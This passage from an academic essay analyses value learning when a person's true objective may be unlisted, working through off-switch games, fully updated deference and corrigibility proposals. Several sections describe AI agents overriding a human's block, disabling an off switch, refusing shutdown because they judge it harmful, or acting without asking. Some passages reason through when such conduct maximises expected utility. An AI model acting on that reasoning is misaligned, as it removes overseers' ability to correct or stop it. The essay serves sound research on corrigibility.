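None of this gives C a value. Karni and Vierø's model produces a number, the "utility of the unknown", for how good or bad an agent takes an undescribed outcome to be. They start with the acts available to the agent and the consequences it knows about, then add a consequence, x₀, defined as "none of the above". A state of the world specifies what each act would lead to. With two acts, f₁ and f₂, and two known consequences, c₁ and c₂, each act can lead to c₁, c₂ or x₀, so there are nine states.

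| | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | s₆ | s₇ | s₈ | s₉ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| f₁ | c₁ | c₂ | c₁ | c₂ | x₀ | x₀ | c₁ | c₂ | x₀ |
| f₂ | c₁ | c₁ | c₂ | c₂ | c₁ | c₂ | x₀ | x₀ | x₀ |

The agent can fully describe the first four states. In the other five, at least one act would lead to something it has never thought of.

Next, the agent ranks bets that assign a consequence to each state. Karni and Vierø require that the parties be able to describe every bet in advance and settle it afterwards. At first they allow only c₁ and c₂ as consequences. Under the standard axioms of expected utility, preferences among these bets determine a unique probability for every state. For example, the agent might be indifferent between getting a prize if any of the states s₅ to s₉ occurs and having a known 25% chance of the same prize. It then gives those five states a total probability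 of 0.25. So the agent can have a definite credence in the unknown without any theory of what the unknown contains, although the bets only measure this credence and don't justify it.

Bets that pay only c₁ and c₂ cannot reveal what x₀ is worth. A bet that pays x₀ in s₁ would make no sense, because no new consequence is discovered there. In s₅ to s₉, however, someone could keep a promise to deliver the newly discovered consequence, whatever it turns out to be. Karni and Vierø therefore allow x₀ as a payoff only in those five states.

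Under this restriction, x₀ is never a payoff in states s₁ to s₄. The usual independence axiom therefore allows the value that the agent places on x₀ in s₅ to s₉ to depend on what the bet pays in s₁ to s₄. An additional axiom, separability, excludes this dependence. Take two bets that have the same payoffs in s₁ to s₄, and suppose that each pays a single prize, or a single lottery over prizes, throughout s₅ to s₉. Separability requires that the agent's ranking of the two bets stay the same if the shared payoffs in s₁ to s₄ are replaced in both bets by the same new ones.

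Their Theorem 3 then states that an agent's preferences satisfy all these axioms if and only if it ranks bets by

Σ π(s) · U(payoff in s) over s₁ to s₄, plus Σ π(s) · U\*(payoff in s) over s₅ to s₉.

Here π is the agent's probability function and U is its utility function for known consequences. The function U\* agrees with U on these consequences and also assigns a number to x₀.

The proof shows how to find that number. Suppose U(c₁) is 100 and U(c₂) is 0. If, in the states where something new turns up, the agent is indifferent between x₀ and a 30% chance of c₁ (with c₂ otherwise), then U\*(x₀) is 30. The number can also fall outside the range of the known consequences' utilities. If the agent finds an even chance of x₀ or c₂ as good as c₁ for certain, U\*(x₀) is 200. If it finds an even chance of x₀ or c₁ only as good as c₂, U\*(x₀) is −100. Karni and Vierø interpret high values as excitement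 about the unknown and low ones as fear, and their axioms permit either.

### The westward route to India

Their example is a voyage from Spain to India. Act f₁ is to take the familiar route around the Cape of Good Hope, and f₂ is to sail west, which nobody has tried. The known consequences are arriving safely (c₁) and sinking (c₂). The sailor is sure that the familiar route will lead to one of these, so s₅, s₆ and s₉ have zero probability. The westward route might lead to something else, so s₇ and s₈ together have a positive probability.

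Karni and Vierø leave the probabilities as symbols. For illustration, let s₁ to s₄ have probabilities of 0.5, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.05, and let s₇ and s₈ have 0.2 and 0.05. With the same utilities as before,

EU(f₁) = 100 · (0.5 + 0.15 + 0.2) = 85

EU(f₂) = 100 · (0.5 + 0.05) + 0.25 · U\*(x₀) = 55 + 0.25 · U\*(x₀).

The sailor goes west only if U\*(x₀) is above 120, which means that she would rather discover something unknown than arrive safely. The unknown has a single utility here, but it still affects her choice because the westward route has a 25% chance of leading to it and the familiar route has none. If both routes had the same chance, the unknown would add the same amount to each route's expected utility and would not affect her choice.

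### From an unknown outcome to an unknown objective

That condition is a problem for the value learner. The sailor doesn't know what she will find, whereas the agent in the running example can describe what the large change would do to the system but doesn't know what that is worth to the person. Whether the person's objective is on the list doesn't depend on what the agent does next, so the catch-all has the same probability, r, under A, B and W. A single utility of the unknown, k, therefore adds r · k to all three. This is the constant from the drop-out argument, so applying Karni and Vierø's model directly leads to the conclusion it seemed to avoid.

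To separate the actions, the agent needs to estimate how likely each one is to disturb something that matters to the person but that the agent cannot represent. Suppose that, if the catch-all is true, the large change has an 80% chance of causing such a disturbance, the small change has a 10% chance, and the null action has none. Let u be the average utility of such a disturbance, and suppose for now that nothing else counts under the catch-all. Then C(A) is 0.8u, C(B) is 0.1u and C(W) is 0. If u is −50, the scores are as follows.

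| r | A | B | W | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 14 | 8.5 | 0 | A |
| 0.5 | −10 | 2.5 | 0 | B |
| 0.9 | −34 | −3.5 | 0 | W |

The agent switches from A to B when r passes 2/9, and from B to W when r passes 2/3. If u is +50, it chooses A for every r up to and including 1.

These results assume that the known benefits are worth nothing if the catch-all is true. But a person with an unlisted wish may still want most of what objectives 1 and 2 describe. If the known benefits count in full alongside the disturbance, C(A) is 20 − 40 = −20 and C(B) is 10 − 5 = 5. The agent then switches to B when r passes 2/7 and never stops altogether, however sure it is that the objective is missing. So to make a choice, the agent needs a view on how much the unknown objective overlaps with the known ones, as well as a utility for the unknown.

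The requirement that bets be settled is also hard to meet. A sailor who runs into an unlisted continent can see that she has done so. But when the agent changes the system, it may see the result without knowing its value to the person. A bet that the person's objective is unlisted can be settled only if the person can explain it and the agent acquires the concepts to understand the explanation.

### Where the number would come from

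Karni and Vierø show that an agent's preferences, if they satisfy the axioms, imply a utility for the unknown. But an agent that has not been built yet has no preferences. The theorem does not help its designers choose between a utility of −50 and one of +50, because a rational agent could have either. That utility also reflects the agent's own fear or excitement about surprises, whereas C(a) should estimate how well an action serves somebody else.

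Steele and Stefánsson argue that an agent can have more to go on than a general taste for surprises. They discuss solar geoengineering, a proposal to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. Nobody has tried it on the scale that climate change would require, so a policy-maker should expect effects she has not listed. Suppose she would go ahead given any one of the events she has listed, but decides against it overall. Her choice implies that she expects geoengineering to turn out worse than abstaining if something unlisted happens, and by enough to outweigh its advantage in the listed cases.

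Designers could use this method on the person the agent serves by showing her the scores for objectives 1 and 2, telling her there is an even chance that both are wrong, and asking which change she wants. At r = 0.5, a preference for the small change implies that C(B) exceeds C(A) by more than 10. She is the right source for this number, provided that she understands the scores and accepts the even chance. If she privately thinks the chance is 0.9, the same answer implies only that C(B) exceeds C(A) by more than about 1.1.

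Steele and Stefánsson acknowledge a limit to the method. It compares what someone wants overall with what she wants in the cases she can fully describe. If she suspects that every case she lists hides a distinction she hasn't thought of, she has no fully described cases to use in the comparison. An untracked feature creates the same problem. For example, a robot with no concept of its distance from the person leaves that distance out of its description of every arm position.

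They also suggest judging the unknown by past surprises. A policy-maker may give the catch-all a negative utility because the unforeseen effects of major technological change have tended to disrupt natural and social systems. The agent in the running example could similarly use a record of earlier changes that people came to regret, or to welcome, for reasons nobody had listed beforehand. Such a record could support both the 80% and the −50. I find this the more promising of the two sources because it doesn't require the person to imagine what she has not thought of. However, the estimates will depend on which changes the designers count as similar. Changes to other people's systems give a larger sample, but this person's own history is closer to what the agent needs to know.

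### A common scale

Even with a good record, we would not know what −50 means. In Karni and Vierø's model, the utility of the unknown gets its unit from a single agent's trade-offs, such as her indifference between x₀ and a 30% chance of arriving safely. Objectives 1 and 2 and the unlisted objectives, however, are rival accounts of what one person wants, and at most one is right. We can learn from her preferences how she trades one outcome against another, but not how a point under an objective she has compares with a point under one she doesn't. The choice of units can determine which action ranks highest, as the earlier example with a third objective showed.

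One convention gives every objective the same range, with the best available action scoring 1 and the worst 0. A, B and W then score 1, 1/3 and 0 on objective 1, and 1, 1 and 0 on objective 2. With equal credences, A averages 1 and B averages 2/3, so A leads by 1/3. An unlisted objective can favour B over A by at most 1, so the catch-all cannot overturn the choice of A, the large change, unless r is above 1/4, however bad that change might be. On the original scale, the catch-all could overturn that choice at r = 0.1 if an unlisted objective favoured B over A by more than 90.

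The convention makes the calculation possible by assuming that the same amount is at stake in every objective. A person who would mildly prefer that the agent leave her desktop icons alone counts the same as a person who would lose her only copy of her medical records. Most people would say the second has more at stake, and a scale that cannot express this leaves out much of the reason to worry about unknown objectives.

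The alternative is to base the scale on something that plausibly has the same value under every objective. If an hour of the person's time meets that condition, designers can state the other scores in hours, so −50 means a loss as bad as fifty hours of wasted work. They could then estimate the stakes from records of how long people spent repairing unwelcome changes. This works for unlisted objectives that differ from the listed ones in some limited respect, such as a wish to keep the old layout, but it fails for an objective under which the value of her time is in doubt. The agent can't tell how much of r belongs to objectives of that kind.

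## Deferring to people who may know the true objective

An agent that cannot tell which change an unlisted objective favours may be working for someone who can. In the running example, it could describe the large change to the person it serves and wait for her to allow or forbid it. Her answer would reflect what she wants even if the agent cannot represent her reasons. Deference, which means letting her decide whether the action goes ahead, therefore seems to let the agent act on the catch-all without first estimating C(A). The agent still has to estimate how much is at stake and how reliable she is, but not which change the unknown objective favours.

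### What an answer is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) provides the standard model. A robot is considering an action that has utility U for a human. She knows U, but the robot does not. The robot wants only to maximise her utility. It can act at once, switch itself off (which has utility 0), or announce the action and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

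Acting at once is worth E[U], so the best the robot can do alone is max(E[U], 0). If it waits and she is rational, she allows the action exactly when U is at least 0. Waiting is then worth E[max(U, 0)]. Since U = max(U, 0) − max(−U, 0), the gain from waiting over acting is

E[max(U, 0)] − E[U] = E[max(−U, 0)],

which is the average loss she would prevent. The gain over switching off is E[max(U, 0)]. Neither can be negative, so waiting is never worse than deciding alone. It is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

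*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, could book an expensive hotel for Alice. The hotel's utility to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60, so booking it is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that she approves, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

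The result depends on the link between her decision and U. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would mix the value of acting with the value of stopping, and the robot would do at least as well by picking the better one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that an agent that can learn nothing more about its reward behaves exactly as if it had the average reward. Uncertainty about the objective matters here because she can reduce it.

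The robot must also be uncertain about U to defer to a fallible human. If it is certain, it gains nothing from her decision and loses whenever she gets it wrong. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a robot that learns from its user's choices. When the user is boundedly rational, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about her utility.

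Without the catch-all, the agent in the running example has no reason to ask about the large change. Both listed objectives favour A over doing nothing, so a rational person would never block it. Asking is therefore worth 20, the same as acting, and it is worth less if the person sometimes blocks the change by mistake.

### Asking about the large change

Now suppose that, if the catch-all is true, A is equally likely to be worth +50 or −50 to the person, and she knows which. Under objectives 1 and 2 she wrongly blocks A 5% of the time. If she blocks it, the agent leaves the system alone and scores 0. Then

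value of doing A = 20(1 − r) + 0 · r

value of asking about A = 0.95 · 20(1 − r) + ½ · 50r = 19(1 − r) + 25r.

Asking is better when 25r is greater than 1 − r, which means when r exceeds 1/26, or just under 4%.

Possible gains and losses under the unknown objective balance in this example, so C(A) is 0, the same as C(W). If C(B) were also set to 0, the catch-all would not affect the choice between A, B and W. But asking is a fourth option, and it is worth 25 under the catch-all because her answer lets the agent keep the gain and avoid the loss. The appeal to symmetry fails here because swapping +50 and −50 leaves the value of asking unchanged.

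Whether the agent should obey a block is a separate calculation. The person blocks A with probability 0.05 if one of the listed objectives is true and 0.5 if the catch-all is true, so a block raises the agent's credence in the catch-all.

| r before asking | Value of doing A | Value of asking | r after a block | Value of A after a block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 19.8 | about 19.1 | about 0.09 | about +14 |
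| 1/26 | about 19.2 | about 19.2 | about 0.29 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 18 | 19.6 | about 0.53 | about −17 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 22 | about 0.91 | about −44 |

The agent should obey her at r = 0.1 but override her at r = 0.01, because at the lower value she is more likely to have made a mistake than to have an objective the agent has missed.

Both decisions have the same threshold, 1/26. Asking and then obeying differs from acting alone only when she says no, so it is the better plan exactly when a no would change the agent's mind. An agent below the threshold could still ask and then make the change even if she says no, since asking has no downside in this example when the agent is free to ignore the answer. Someone who saw only the question could not tell this agent from an obedient one.

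If a block ruled out only A and left the agent free to make the small change, the agent would lose less from a mistaken block. The threshold would then fall to 1/51, provided that B is worth 0 under the catch-all.

### Stakes and knowledge

The example assumes that the large change could be worth 50 or −50 and that the person knows which. Neither assumption follows from "none of these", and the result depends on both. Suppose A is worth +m or −m under the catch-all, and her answer matches the unknown objective with probability t. Asking is then worth m(t − ½) under the catch-all, and the agent asks when r · m(t − ½) is greater than 1 − r.

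| Stakes under the catch-all (m) | How often her answer matches the unknown objective (t) | The agent asks when r is above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 100% | 0.04 |
| 50 | 75% | 0.07 |
| 50 | 60% | 0.17 |
| 50 | 50% | never |
| 5 | 100% | 0.29 |
| 500 | 100% | 0.004 |

The stakes still need a common scale, but the agent does not have to know which change the unknown objective favours. This makes the stakes easier to estimate than C(A) and C(B), because designers often have a better idea of how much a change could matter than of whether people will like it.

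The second assumption is easy to accept when the unlisted wish is ordinary. Someone who wants to keep the old layout of her files will recognise a plan that moves them. The assumption is harder to accept when a plan's effects are slow or technical, or when the true objective is what she would want after long reflection that she has not yet done. In those cases her answer may be little better than chance, and the catch-all gives the agent no reason to ask for it.

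### People who answer wrongly

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn against giving every human an off switch. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool is nearly certain about what it should do, while the toddler has little idea, so letting the toddler stop the car would be irresponsible.

For a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they derive the incentive to wait as

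Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π is the probability that the human allows the action, as a function of U, and π′ is how steeply that probability rises with U. Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty about U and with how closely her decision follows what is good for her. The second is what the robot would lose if she overruled it for reasons unrelated to U. If the robot becomes more certain about U while she stays equally fallible, it will eventually stop waiting for her decision.

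Neth shows that even a small chance of a misleading answer can make it better for Rob not to ask. Suppose Rob now thinks the hotel's utility is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking without asking has an expected utility of 40, and asking has an expected utility of 40.5 if Alice always answers truthfully. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, the expected utility of asking falls to 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob should book without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%. Alice might mislead Rob because the line is bad, because she is lying, or because she is deceiving herself. For any error rate above zero, Neth can construct a similar case by making Rob more confident.

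A catch-all would make Rob more willing to ask. If it has the same stakes as before, with the hotel worth +50 or −50 and Alice knowing which, and she misleads Rob 5% of the time on everything else, Rob asks when its residual credence r is above about 6%. Ordinary doubt shrinks as Rob learns which listed objective is right, but doubt about the list may not. Designers might therefore set r high, but if every relevant objective is on the list, an agent that always asks about A loses one point each time through mistaken blocks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a similar loss in simulations. A robot served its users best when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and exaggerating that uncertainty did more harm when the robot had more actions to choose from.

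Neth's argument also distinguishes deferring from learning. At an error rate of 2%, Rob loses nothing by hearing Alice's answer, because it will book the hotel whatever she says. The statistician I. J. Good published a theorem in 1967 that free information never makes a decision worse, but it applies to an agent that listens and then chooses freely, not to one that hands over the choice.

Even an agent's willingness to listen depends on assumptions. Good's theorem holds for agents that maximise expected utility and are certain they will update by Bayes's rule. Neth doubts that real machines would have this certainty, because exact updating is computationally intractable and a sophisticated agent would know its updating might fail. Agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes or have imprecise probabilities can also have reason to refuse free information.

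Neth accepts that Rob is right to ignore an answer that is probably mistaken, provided Rob's prior beliefs are reasonable. But the off-switch result was appealing because designers who could not write down the correct objective could rely on the robot to defer, and writing down the correct prior over objectives is presumably just as hard. A robot with a strange prior could make an irreversible change, such as a climate intervention that turns the sky orange, because it believed that anybody who objected would probably be confused.

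### Errors in the robot's own model

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) studies assistance games, technically called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which the programmers may have made a mistake. In this example, the human is almost perfectly reliable and the fault lies in the robot. At each step, the human recommends an action and the robot decides whether to follow the recommendation. A safe action is worth 1 to her. A risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only she knows which, so it is worth either 2 or −50.

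In 10% of cases, a sign error has changed the robot's formula to 2 + 52θ. The robot then values the risky action at either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes that action whatever she recommends. In 5% of cases, the robot has this error and θ is 1, so she loses 50, which contributes 2.5 to her expected loss. Since she can never gain more than 2, she expects to lose overall, whatever strategy she uses.

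Adding a shutdown button does not help. The faulty robot values shutting down at 0 and carrying on at 2 or 54, so it ignores an instruction to shut down. It is uncertain about θ, as it should be under the theory, but stopping is worse under every value of θ it considers. Carey notes that a wrong prior has the same effect. For example, a robot with the correct formula but no credence in θ = 1 would expect to gain 2 from the risky action and would treat an instruction to stop as a mistake. This does not contradict the off-switch theorem, which assumes that the robot's beliefs about the human's utility are correct.

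A catch-all could repair this example. The faulty robot expects 28 on average from carrying on, and it assumes that the human errs less than 1% of the time, so a shutdown instruction has a probability below 0.01 under either value of θ on its list. If the robot also has a residual credence r, with the earlier stakes of +50 or −50 and a human who knows which applies, it obeys when 25r is greater than 0.28(1 − r). A residual credence of a little over 1% is enough, because the instruction is so unlikely under the listed values that even a small catch-all can account for it better.

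The repair works only if the programmers enter the catch-all correctly. If the same sign error led the robot to take "stop" as evidence that the action is good, the catch-all would make it more likely to continue. Carey argues more generally that a shutdown button is a last resort for when other safeguards have failed, and that it should not depend on the prior, the reward function and the categories of action all being correct.

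The last item on that list matters most for objectives an agent cannot represent. Carey describes a robot that treats two of the human's actions, a better one and a worse one, as the same action. It predicts her perfectly, since she always does what the robot classifies as that action, but on its own turn it always does the worse one. If the better action is shutting down, the robot can ignore her instructions indefinitely without noticing a conflict. A catch-all doesn't help here, because the robot never registers a block.

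### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about the objective only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this is an important limitation. A robot with other sources of information might do better to disable its off switch, learn from those sources, and then decide for itself. Critics of value learning have developed this into a broader objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference. They argue that an agent that has learned all it can from people has no further reason to defer to them.

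In the running example at r = 0.1, asking is worth 19.6. Suppose the agent could instead watch the person for a month, without losing any value by doing so, and learn for certain what the large change is worth to her. It would then make the change whenever that is good for her, without the risk that she mistakenly blocks it. This plan is worth 0.9 · 20 + 0.1 · 25 = 20.5. If she could switch the agent off during the month, before it finished learning, the agent would have a reason to stop her. After the month, it would have nothing left to learn from her decisions. An agent that foresees this has a reason to resist from the start.

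Designers cannot preserve deference just by giving the agent a doubt that no evidence can resolve, because the person's answer is also evidence. If nothing she says or does bears on the unknown objective, the agent can only average over it, and with C(A) at 0 it goes ahead with the large change. Deference would last only if nothing about her were informative except her decision about this action. That is hard to arrange, because whatever leads her to block a change will usually show up in the rest of her behaviour.

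The catch-all seems to avoid this problem, because the agent cannot represent the objective it would need to learn. If objectives 1 and 2 were the only possibilities, the agent could learn from a few observations which is true, and then predict her answer to every later question. Under the catch-all, when she blocks a change, the agent learns that she doesn't want it but not why. That gives it little basis for predicting what she will think of the next change, so her answers could stay informative for a long time.

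However, an agent can learn to predict her answers without understanding her reasons. Suppose it predicts that she will allow A, and such predictions are right with probability p if the catch-all is true. Under the catch-all, doing A without asking is then worth 50(2p − 1), and asking first is worth 50p, which is 50(1 − p) more. Let r now be the agent's credence at the moment of choice, and keep the 5% rate of mistaken blocks under the listed objectives. As p rises, r must be higher for asking to be the better choice.

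| Accuracy of the agent's prediction (p) | The agent asks when r is above |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.04 |
| 90% | 0.17 |
| 99% | 0.67 |
| 100% | never |

The person can see some difference that the agent can't, and this keeps p below 100%. If two plans have the same description in the agent's terms and she objects to only one of them, no amount of data will let the agent predict her answers perfectly, so it has a lasting reason to ask. That reason disappears if the agent acquires the missing feature, and a capable agent that wants to serve her well will look for it. The catch-all can therefore postpone fully updated deference only until the agent can see what she sees.

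To keep deferring after that, the agent would have to believe that its own conclusion, drawn from all the evidence including her objections, is still worse than her decision. A designer who decides to switch the agent off believes this about it. The catch-all comes closer to the designer's belief than doubt between listed objectives does, since it implies that any objective the agent settles on from its list is wrong. But an agent that knew how its conclusions were wrong would correct them, so to keep deferring it has to believe they are wrong in a way that she can correct and it can't.

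Some defenders of utility uncertainty deny that any of this is a problem. Suppose the agent gave the true objective some prior credence, has updated on everything it can observe, and now refuses to shut down because it expects shutdown to be bad for people. If it is right, people are better off when it refuses, and if it is wrong, it has made a factual mistake, which more capable agents should make less often. On this view, the objection mixes up two other difficulties: the prior may leave out the true objective, and developers under competitive pressure may select systems more for getting things done than for having accurate beliefs.

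The reply is that the defence assumes away its opponents' concern. They want an agent that accepts correction because they doubt anyone can write a prior or a learning procedure that would arrive at the right objective, even with unlimited data. An agent that is uncertain about utility still needs such a procedure. Its uncertainty could still be useful as a stopgap if agents remain far from having learned all they can, or if scientific understanding of human preferences keeps pace with machines' abilities.

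The reply seems to me decisive for the catch-all. The defence assumes that the true objective is among the hypotheses the agent can learn, and the catch-all is the hypothesis that it is not. If that assumption is false, an agent can have true beliefs about every physical fact and still optimise for something nobody wants.

### When the agent knows things the person does not

So far we have assumed that the person knows everything relevant about the proposed action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and finds that an agent can have reason to bypass even a perfectly rational human.

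In their main example, an assistant writes code to delete some files. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of the operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. Each possibility is equally likely, and neither can tell the other what they know. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
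| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human does best to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code averages −1, and to agree on version 2.0, where it averages +2. The pair then earn 1 on average. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Their average rises to 7/4 because they now gain the +3 from harmless legacy code on version 1.0, which she would have refused.

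Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without lowering their shared payoff if it knows nothing relevant that the human doesn't also know. It never needs to defer if the human knows nothing relevant that it doesn't. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the assistant ask less. In a variant of the game with three versions of the operating system, the human at first sees only the first digit of the version number, and under the best plan the assistant asks about both types of code. When she sees the full number, the assistant runs one type without asking under the best plan, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can also make the assistant defer less often.

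These plans maximise the payoff that the model gives to both players, but Garber and colleagues still worry about them because that payoff may not capture everything the human wants. An assistant that runs legacy code without asking the human first is making the right choice according to the payoffs in the table. But if she also wants something the table omits, such as keeping one of the files, she gets no chance to object.

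Private information also weakens the argument for asking in the running example. If the person does not know that the large change will delete her old backups, she may approve it even if she has the kind of unlisted wish that the catch-all covers. The agent then learns little about that wish from her approval. A full explanation would help, but the agent may not know which of the plan's many effects to mention, since it cannot represent what she cares about.

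### Obedience that does not depend on doubt

According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the off-switch result holds when uncertainty about the objective is calibrated and human interventions are sufficiently rational signals of that objective. Other researchers have looked for designs that need neither condition. Soares and colleagues introduced this goal in 2015 and called it corrigibility. A corrigible agent accepts shutdown, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, and preserves their ability to make corrections. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) narrows the problem to shutdown requests made in specified circumstances, and does not forbid an agent from encouraging its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

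The most direct approach is to hard-code obedience. In Carey's game, if the robot must shut down on command, the human can recommend the safe action and order the robot to stop if it takes the risky one. She then gets 1 in the 90% of cases where the robot works and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9. But if a faulty robot can reach its goal by a route where the shutdown button doesn't work, it will take that route. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes even a working robot shut down. Rewarding it exactly as much as it expected to get by continuing makes it indifferent, so even a trivial benefit from avoiding the button would lead it to do so. Carey therefore calls for a small, verified shutdown module that the rest of the system has no incentive to remove or avoid.

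In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) tries to remove the incentive by changing the agent's reward. The agent can reject corrections without penalty. Its reward for an action is the value it predicts the action would have if it rejected corrections, whether or not it does, plus a small bonus if it accepts them. The agent also considers only its immediate reward.

Suppose the large change is worth 20, disabling the off switch first would cost 0.5, and there is a 5% chance of a block.

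| Plan | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation, with a bonus of 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do A and ignore a block | 20 | 20 |
| Do A and accept a block | 19 | 20.1 |
| Disable the switch, then do A | 19.5 | 19.5, or 19.6 if it accepts corrections |

Under the original goal, the agent would ignore the person. After the transformation, its best option is to make the same change but stop if she objects. Hudson proves that, under certain conditions, the new goal leads to the same actions as the old one as long as nobody requests a correction. He also reports that agents learned the intended behaviour in two simple grid-based simulations. For the construction to work, interfering with the correction signal must leave the agent worse off, since otherwise it has no strict reason to avoid interfering.

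This agent obeys whether r is 0 or 0.99, so it avoids both Carey's objection about wrong priors and the problem of fully updated deference. But its doubts no longer influence what it proposes. It still starts on the large change, and the person has to notice and object.

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes what an obedient agent needs from the person and its surroundings. It calls an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions: it shuts down when the person asks; it keeps her vigilant, meaning that she asks whenever, given what she knows, stopping has higher expected utility than continuing; and it is cautious, meaning that shutting it down would not itself be harmful on average. Such an agent cannot, on average, leave her worse off than the neutral level of zero. It stops whenever stopping is better in expectation, and otherwise continuing is at least as good,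 so its average result is at least as good as that of always stopping. Because the agent is cautious, always stopping has an expected utility of at least zero.

The proof refers to the person's true utility but doesn't require the agent to represent it, so it applies even when her objective is missing from the agent's list. The difficulty lies instead in the other two conditions. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also aims for an agent that stays open to correction rather than one that encodes all of human morality, and it too assumes some human vigilance to show that its design is beneficial. An agent can be perfectly obedient and still leave the person unable to judge when to stop it, if it floods her with requests or describes its plans only in terms of the objectives it knows.

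Thornley's proposal, as *The Veto Variable* describes it, relies on incomplete preferences between shorter and longer periods of operation, and it doesn't need uncertainty about the objective either. Carey and Everitt's condition of caution still has to hold, whichever design secures obedience. An agent that runs a hospital's power supply may do great harm by stopping when asked. To know that it can stop safely, the agent or its designers need to know something about how the null action scores under objectives not on the list.

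## Caution and halting when the objective may be unknown

A cautious agent that may have missed the true objective expects large, unfamiliar or irreversible changes to do worse on the unknown objective than small or reversible ones, and it expects doing nothing to be safest of all. This is a claim about C(a), the expected utility of an action if the catch-all is true. The drop-out argument works only if C is the same for every action, so an agent that accepts this claim has a reason to let its residual credence affect its choice. If that credence is high enough, the agent halts without being told to. It is difficult to show, however, that the actions that look risky would do worse on the unknown objective.

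### Where caution changes the choice

Suppose that C is −50 for the large change, −5 for the small change and 0 for the null action. These are the scores from the earlier estimate of disturbances, except that the large change is now certain to disturb something, instead of 80% likely. Then

EU(A) = 20(1 − r) − 50r = 20 − 70r

EU(B) = 10(1 − r) − 5r = 10 − 15r

EU(W) = 0.

A beats B when 55r is less than 10, so the agent makes the large change while r is below 2/11, or about 18%. Between 2/11 and 2/3 it makes the small change, and above 2/3 it does nothing. Between 2/11 and 2/7 the large change still beats doing nothing, so an agent that considered only those two options would make the large change when it should have looked for a smaller one.

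The switching points depend heavily on the size of the losses.

| Loss from A and B if the catch-all is true | Agent switches from A to B at r = | Agent switches from B to W at r = |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| 50 and 5 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| 500 and 50 | 0.02 | 0.17 |

Designers who tell an agent to halt whenever r passes a fixed threshold are therefore also choosing a number for these losses, and the basis for any such number is disputed.

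There are some general reasons to give A the largest loss. The person has usually had time to fix whatever she most disliked about her system, so its present state already reflects wishes that the agent cannot represent, and a larger change overwrites more of that state. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy for the true objective brings about a catastrophe, unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about that objective. Such an agent would do better to follow the best policy available without the proxy. If the agent's capabilities are limited enough, however, the proxy is useful.

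In the running example, A scores highest on the listed objectives, so it is the action most exposed to this problem. But the theorem concerns agents with great power to find extreme outcomes, and an agent choosing among three ordinary options has little of that power. The theorem supports caution about highly optimised plans more than about large changes as such.

### Learning from past surprises

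The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin have tried to justify caution without estimating C. *Inductive Reasoning About Unawareness* (Grant and Quiggin 2012) shows that, in the standard logic of knowledge, nobody can believe that there are propositions of which they are unaware. Grant and Quiggin argue that induction can support this belief even though deduction cannot. Everybody has repeatedly come across possibilities they had not considered and has seen other people overlook things, so each person has reason to expect more surprises. Experience can also show that the results of some familiar actions are well understood.

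Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Bounded Awareness, Heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, turn this into a decision rule. The decision-maker first excludes any plan that past experience suggests is open to bad surprises, then chooses among the rest by ordinary expected utility. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had objected that a strong precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all", because regulation, inaction and everything in between all carry some risk. Grant and Quiggin reply that the principle makes sense only when there is a secure option, one that is not open to surprises.

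Their main example uses symbols, and the following numbers satisfy its conditions. A project brings a benefit of 20 and has a 50% chance of causing damage. The decision-maker thinks any damage would be 20, so the project looks worth 10. In fact, there is a 20% chance that the hazard is a worse kind, which she has never considered and whose damage would be 200. A study costing 2 would reveal which kind of hazard it is. Someone who knew about both kinds could work out how well each rule does.

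| Rule | What the decision-maker does | Expected value, counting both hazards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximise expected utility over the known hazard | Skips the study and approves the project | −8 |
| Strong precautionary principle | Rejects both the study and the project | 0 |
| Weaker principle, with a fallback | Studies, then approves only if the hazard is the milder kind | 6 |

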